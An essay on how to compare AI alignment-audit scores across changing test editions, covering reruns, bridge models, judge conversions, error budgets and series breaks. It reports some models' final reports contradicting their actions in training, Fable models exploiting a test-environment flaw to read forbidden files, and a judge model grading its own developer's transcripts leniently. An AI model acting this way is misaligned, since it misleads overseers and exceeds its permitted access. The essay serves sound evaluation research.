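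The clearest warning against comparing editions is in Anthropic's Sonnet 5 card, which omits the comparison with Mythos 5. According to the software vendor Bike4Mind's page *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, access to Mythos 5 stopped on 12 June after a US export-control directive. This probably explains why the model was unavailable on 30 June. It was back in the comparison by 24 July.

Anthropic's claim that Opus 5.5 had the best scores to date compares it with older models as well as recent ones. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had listed very long sessions and impossible tasks among the audit's blind spots, and the new edition covered more of both. The claim is probably true, since the order of the models has been consistent. But for any older model that did not run on the broader test, the claim depends on a chain of earlier comparisons.

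Using the same tool doesn't make the results a series either. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in autumn 2025, but Petri has since reached version 3.0. In the April card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic also listed its Petri comparisons with outside models separately from its own audit's main results, so anyone following one series has to check which set a score belongs to.

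### A like-for-like comparison within one card

The September card also contains a comparison across several releases that is more reliable than the audit averages. Anthropic had one judge search training episodes from every model since Opus 4.6 for cases where the model's final report contradicted what it had done. The company reported some results separately for training environments that the oldest models had also used.

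On those shared environments, the judge flagged 0.59% of episodes for Opus 4.6, 0.46% for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. The scenarios and the judge were the same for all three models, so the fall of about 70% from Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5.1 can be read directly from these rates. Over its full training mix, Opus 4.6 had a rate of only about 0.45%. Comparing that figure with 0.18% would understate the improvement, because the two rates cover different mixes of environments.

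Anthropic did not compare rates of attempted cheating, as opposed to successful cheating, across models trained on different environments, because those rates depended so heavily on the environment.

This comparison was possible because the old episodes still existed and one judge could score them all. It cost less than running the old models again. But these were training episodes, and a model's behaviour changes while it trains, so the results don't show how the finished models behave in an audit.

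### Where reruns fall short

Each rerun costs money, and the number of reruns grows quickly. If a developer releases one model per edition and reruns every earlier model each time, it needs 45 reruns over ten editions. If it reruns at most three older models per edition, it needs 24. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* page reports that running the model through its Intelligence Index, a set of ten capability evaluations, cost $8,708. At that price, rerunning five older models would add about $43,500 to every edition. An audit has a different cost structure because the auditor and the judge, as well as the target, produce text.

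Adaptive testing would reduce the cost of testing by 97 to 99% on several of the safety benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied. But it requires a calibrated set of prompts, which an audit with freely written conversations doesn't have.

Even a complete rerun can be unfair to one of the models. Developers often write new scenarios after something has gone wrong, usually with an older model. In September, Anthropic included scenarios that continue real sessions in which a model had behaved destructively or recklessly. This is a sensible way to find failures, but it selects scenarios that a particular model is known to handle badly.

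Suppose an old and a new model are equally safe, and each fails in 10% of situations, mostly different ones. The developer adds 100 scenarios based on the old model's failures to 1,900 ordinary ones. If the old model fails on all 100 again and the new one on 10 of them, their failure rates are

old: (190 + 100) / 2,000 = 14.5%

new: (190 + 10) / 2,000 = 10%

The new model seems to fail about a third less often, although neither model is safer than the other. The effect would be smaller in practice, because some failures happen by chance and don't recur. A developer can avoid the problem by reporting incident-based scenarios separately, or by drawing them from the failures of several models, including the newest.

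Comparing each model only with its immediate predecessor can also hide a slow decline. If every score has a standard error of 0.05, the difference between two models has a 95% margin of about 0.14. Suppose each of five successive models is 0.08 worse than the one before. Developers could accurately report no clear change on each model's card, even though the fifth model would be 0.40 worse than the model before the first. At least one of the rerun models should therefore be much older.

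A rerun also can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold the developer set on an earlier edition's scale. The developer could define the threshold relative to a model instead, for example by promising extra safeguards for any model that scores worse than Opus 5. Any edition that includes Opus 5 could check this. But the promise would lapse if Opus 5 became unavailable, and "worse than Opus 5" might mean something different in an edition with different scenarios.

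Readers most often ask whether a new model is better than the last few. Rerunning the older models still gives the best evidence for this and needs the fewest assumptions. Linking is worth the extra work when an old model is no longer available, when scores must be compared with a fixed threshold, or when the series has become too long to rerun.

### How other safety series handle change

One alternative is to keep the test unchanged and keep adding models. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) began with five benchmarks and 24 models, partly because developers had been reporting results on such different tests. Keeping the scenarios the same has made models from different years fairly easy to compare, but it has also led to the saturation described earlier.

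Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* also adds each new model release to existing benchmarks. It has 17 benchmarks and keeps their items private so they don't end up in training data. Coverage is uneven, with 54 models on the test of safeguards against chemical misuse and 20 on the test of cheating by agents. Gray Swan takes its attacks from public competitions, which helps keep the tests difficult. But if it adds new attacks to an existing benchmark, it will have to rerun the old models or mark the results as a new version.

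MLCommons, an industry consortium, grades systems in its AILuminate benchmark relative to reference systems, so grading on new prompts requires rerunning the references. If the new prompts are twice as hard for every system, the reference also fails twice as often, and the grade stays the same. But changing the reference can change the grade. A system that responds unsafely to 2% of prompts has half the failure rate of a reference at 4% and twice that of a reference at 1%. When the reference changes, some systems therefore need to be graded against both the old and new references, as with win rates.

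The safety index that Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December 2026 gives refusals of harmful requests more weight than answers to harmless ones. The first version leaves out areas where the right response is a matter of judgment, such as bias and manipulation. This should keep the scoring standard fairly stable, since people are less likely to change their minds about the harms that remain. Artificial Analysis plans to add the disputed areas later, and the wider coverage could then change a model's score. The launch article at least preserves a dated record of the original results, while a separate leaderboard shows current ones.

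The models in that index can also change while keeping the same name. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services, where a company may alter its safety filters at any time. It runs open-weight models on its own machines without such filters, so they are better candidates for linking future versions of the index.

Epoch AI's approach to capability benchmarks, described earlier, goes furthest towards linking. It combines many benchmarks into one index by fitting all the models and benchmarks jointly, so a model doesn't need to take every test. The benchmarks stay fixed, but their estimated difficulty can shift whenever new results arrive. An alignment index could work the same way if the tests shared enough models and no judge had changed within a test. Those conditions are much easier to meet when tests are scored with answer keys than with judges.

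Petri is a toolbox rather than a series, so its users decide what to keep constant. Comparisons made with Petri have used a panel of judges from three developers, which reduces the influence of any one company's model but means users have to keep three judges fixed. In version 3.0, Anthropic split the auditor and the target into separate components, which should make it easier to change one without the other. An optional add-on called Dish can make conditions harder to keep constant, because it gives the target the system prompt and surrounding software of a real product, both of which can change whenever the product does. Anthropic has handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, which may help outsiders maintain a series that doesn't depend on one developer.

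### A procedure for a linked edition

Together, the steps below cover the case in which the scenarios, the auditor and the judge all change. No developer needs every step for every release.

1. Freeze the old edition. The developer saves the scenarios, all the transcripts, the exact versions and prompts of the auditor and judge, and a log of any repairs to the test environments.
2. Retain some old scenarios. They should make up at least a fifth of the new edition and represent the whole of the old one, not only its hardest or most discriminating parts.
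3. Choose bridge models, meaning older models that run through the complete new edition. Three is a bare minimum. They should cover a wide range of scores and include one from the oldest edition that can still be reproduced, as well as an open-weight model.
4. Have both judges score the same stored transcripts. The sample should contain extra cases of serious misbehaviour, which would otherwise be too rare to show how the new judge treats them. Each judge should also score part of the sample twice.
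5. Check the order before fitting any conversion. If the two judges agree with each other clearly less than each agrees with itself, the developer should rescore the old transcripts instead of converting old scores.
6. Fit the simplest conversion that the data support. With three bridge models this is usually a constant shift. The developer then leaves out each bridge model in turn and predicts its score from the others.
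7. Publish the unconverted results first, followed by the converted ones with their linking error. The bridge models' scores on both editions should appear too, so that readers can check the conversion.

The log in step 1 matters because small repairs can make two runs incomparable. Anthropic reports that during outside testing, Fable 5.1 used a flaw in a partner's closed test environment to read files it should not have had access to. Fable 5 had done the same earlier. The partner fixed the flaw before running Opus 5, so nobody knows whether Opus 5 would have used it. Without a record of the repair, Opus 5's clean result would look like better behaviour.

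Rescoring in step 4 is cheap compared with running new sessions. If a transcript averages 50,000 tokens (the words and parts of words that companies charge by), the 4,100 transcripts for one target would total 205 million tokens. Reading them all once would cost $820 with Opus 5.5 as the judge, at the $4 per million tokens that Franzen gives, and $1,640 with Fable 5.2, at the price listed in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Reading accounts for most of the bill because a judge writes much less than it reads.

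The stored sample should also include other developers' models if the audit compares them. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them, which no model had done since Opus 4.7. If Mythos 5.1 became the next judge and was told which model had written each transcript, a conversion based only on Claude models would build this leniency into the scale and be wrong for other developers' models.

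For each bridge model, the developer can separate the effect of the new judge from that of everything else. Suppose a model scored 1.8 in the old edition. The new judge scores the model's old transcripts at 2.1, and the model scores 2.4 on the new edition. The judge link is 0.3, and the scenario link, which here includes the new auditor, is also 0.3. If the other bridge models show similar differences, a new model that scores 2.0 would have scored about 1.4 on the old scale. Running the bridge models on the retained scenarios with both auditors would show how much of the scenario link comes from the auditor.

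Publishing the details in step 7 would let outsiders check the result. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the transparency and verifiability of that card with those of four earlier Anthropic cards. With the bridge models' scores, a review like this could also test whether the claimed improvements in the models hold. The models also need exact names, because outsiders can't use an unnamed model as a bridge. Kaiyom and colleagues mention that the UK's AI Safety Institute once reported results for five models without identifying them.

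### The error budget

Suppose an old model's score, converted to the new scale, is 0.15 worse than the new model's. Each score has a sampling error of 0.05, the judge link adds 0.08 and the scenario link adds 0.06. All four figures are standard errors. If they are independent, their squares add up:

sampling only: √(0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.071, and 0.15 / 0.071 = 2.1

with both links: √(0.05² + 0.05² + 0.08² + 0.06²) = 0.122, and 0.15 / 0.122 = 1.2

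If the two models were equally good, a difference of at least 2.1 standard errors would arise by chance about 3% of the time, and a difference of at least 1.2 standard errors about 22% of the time. The 95% interval for the improvement widens from [0.01, 0.29] to [−0.09, 0.39], so the new model might be slightly worse. A card that reported only the sampling error would make this look like a clear improvement.

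Two-thirds of the variance here comes from the links, so running more sessions would not help much. The table compares some ways to use the effort.

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Size of a 0.15 difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Convert the old score through both links | 0.122 | 1.2 |
| The same, with four times as many sessions for both models | 0.106 | 1.4 |
| Rescore the old model's own transcripts, then convert through the scenario link only | 0.093 | 1.6 |
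| Rerun the old model in the new edition | 0.071 | 2.1 |

Rescoring helps more than quadrupling the sessions and probably costs far less. A rerun is better still because it needs neither link. Evaluators producing a linked edition should therefore rerun every model they can and convert only the scores of models that are no longer available.

The figures for the links are invented, but their size is plausible. When Zhang and Yang compared two versions of Qwen as judges, the differences between the two versions' scores for the same item had a standard deviation of 1.14 points. With 200 stored transcripts that varied as much, the standard error of the average shift would be 1.14 / √200, or 0.08. With 4,100 transcripts, it would be 0.02. The scenario link is harder to improve. If the shift varies between bridge models with a standard deviation of 0.10, three models give a standard error of 0.06,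 and halving that error would take twelve models.

The calculation can still be too optimistic. If the developer estimates both links from the same few models, their errors may be correlated. A correlation of 0.5 raises the standard error from 0.122 to 0.141, and the difference falls to 1.1 standard errors. The formula also leaves out bias, which can be much larger than 0.08 if the new judge is harsher only about some behaviours.

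Linking error also doesn't average out across models. If a developer compares five new models with one converted old score, all five comparisons contain the same error. They could all show an improvement because the conversion is slightly off, and a reader might mistake them for five separate pieces of evidence.

The error builds up over a long series. After four changes of edition, each with the same two independent links, the standard error of a difference between the first and last models is

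√(0.05² + 0.05² + 4 × (0.08² + 0.06²)) = 0.21

Only a difference of more than about 0.42 would then be clear. A series could reach this point within a few months at the pace of 2026, when Anthropic published five cards between June and September. If a model from the first edition can still run on the newest edition, a direct comparison brings the margin back to 0.14.

### When to declare a break

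Sometimes the honest course is to end one series and start another. A developer should declare a break if any of these conditions holds:

- More than the judge has changed, and no model has run on both editions.
- The judges put the same transcripts in a different order, by more than their own inconsistency can explain, and the developer can't rescore the old transcripts.
- The bridge models move by clearly different amounts, or in opposite directions, and no simple conversion predicts the one left out.
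- The developer has changed what counts as good behaviour and has no scores under both definitions.
- The standard error of a linked difference is more than half the smallest difference that would matter.

The last condition is a rule of thumb, based on requiring that a difference large enough to matter be at least two standard errors. If an improvement of 0.15 matters, the standard error has to be 0.075 or less. The rerun in the table meets this limit, with a standard error of 0.071, but neither of the conversions does, even with more sessions or rescored transcripts. A developer that cared only about differences of 0.3 or more could use any of the methods in the table.

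The developer should choose this limit before it sees the new scores. Otherwise it may be tempted to link the editions when the trend looks good and to declare a break when it looks bad. For the same reason, it might be better for an outside evaluator to make the decision.

A break can apply to one dimension at a time. If only the definition of overrefusal has changed, the scores for fraud can continue. An overall average that includes overrefusal needs a break too, unless the developer also publishes a version that excludes overrefusal.

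After a break, charts should not join the old and new scores with a line, and the new series needs its own version number. Artificial Analysis, for example, labels its capability index version 4.3.2 and also numbers the versions of several component tests. A threshold from the old series doesn't carry over, so the developer has to justify a new one from the behaviour it is meant to prevent. One way is to have people read transcripts on either side of the proposed score and decide which call for extra safeguards.

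The first edition of the new series can still include results for every older model that remains available. A missing model can also be added later, as when Mythos 5 returned to Anthropic's comparison in July.
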